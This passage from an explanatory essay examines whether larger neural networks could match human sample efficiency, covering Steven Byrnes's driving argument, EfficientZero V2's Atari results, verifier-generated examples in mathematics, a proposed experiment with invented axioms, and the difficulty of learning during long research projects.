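Steven Byrnes agrees that it's unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with a self-driving car's entire training, but he argues that the brain would still do better in a fair comparison. Suppose a program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then practise in a real car for 30 hours. Byrnes says no existing learning algorithm could become a human-level driver this way. If one could, he says, companies would already be using it, because it would be much easier than what they do now. The resulting network might be too large for a car's computer, but he doesn't think size is the obstacle.

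In his view, the brain uses a different kind of algorithm, one that builds a model of the world and plans with it. Some evidence suggests that this saves data. EfficientZero V2, a program that Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to predict how a video game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. After about two hours of play per game, its average score on 26 Atari games was higher than that of human testers. A few very high scores raised the average, and the program beat people on only 15 of the games. It did badly where success required long exploration before any reward. Still, its method of learning let a relatively small network learn many of these games from little experience.

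Byrnes goes much further and guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train and run an AI with human-level abilities. Such a card couldn't hold close to 10¹⁴ parameters. His guess depends on an algorithm that nobody has demonstrated, so it isn't evidence against the size argument. But he and Patel both think that human learning differs from how current language models learn, and neither expects more parameters to remove that difference. Gwern explains human learning by size, but only in combination with a training method that nobody has tried at that scale.

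### Whether original mathematics needs sample efficiency

Models that needed at least tens of thousands of times as much text as a person have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove. Solving hard problems therefore doesn't require learning from as little data as a person does. Patel argues similarly about office work that a company can afford to train a model very inefficiently because it pays for the training once and then uses the model in billions of conversations.

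Needing many examples is less of a problem in mathematics than in most fields, because a system can create its own examples and check them with a verifier. AlphaTensor practised on puzzles that a program had built from their solutions, and NanoProof learned from its own successful proofs. If a network needs a million examples to learn a technique, a computer can often produce them, whereas in biology each example might require an experiment.

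Examples are scarce when nobody can check the answer quickly. Mathematicians took decades to learn how useful Grothendieck's definitions would be, and no program can produce thousands of comparable cases with reliable verdicts. A learner that gets more from each case would have an advantage in choosing definitions and research questions. But a language model has also read about far more proposed definitions than a mathematician has, including many that led nowhere.

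A direct test would use a mathematical system invented for the purpose, so that no model could have read about it. Researchers would train models of different sizes on the same text, give each the axioms and twenty worked examples, and compare what they prove and which questions they ask. If the larger models needed far fewer examples to do well, that would support this version of the size argument. The experiments with scarce text measured prediction and performance on fairly easy questions, so they don't show whether larger models would need fewer examples to do new mathematics.

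Long projects raise a different difficulty, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works. After a year of failed attempts, a mathematician understands a problem better than at the start because the work has changed the strengths of many synapses. A model has to keep whatever it learns from its failures in writing, as the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem did by exchanging messages. A company could instead update the parameters during a project, but the model would then have to learn from a few hundred failures on one problem, with no large supply of similar problems to practise on. Sample efficiency could matter a great deal in that case, and a model with more parameters might still learn too little from each failure if its training method stayed the same.
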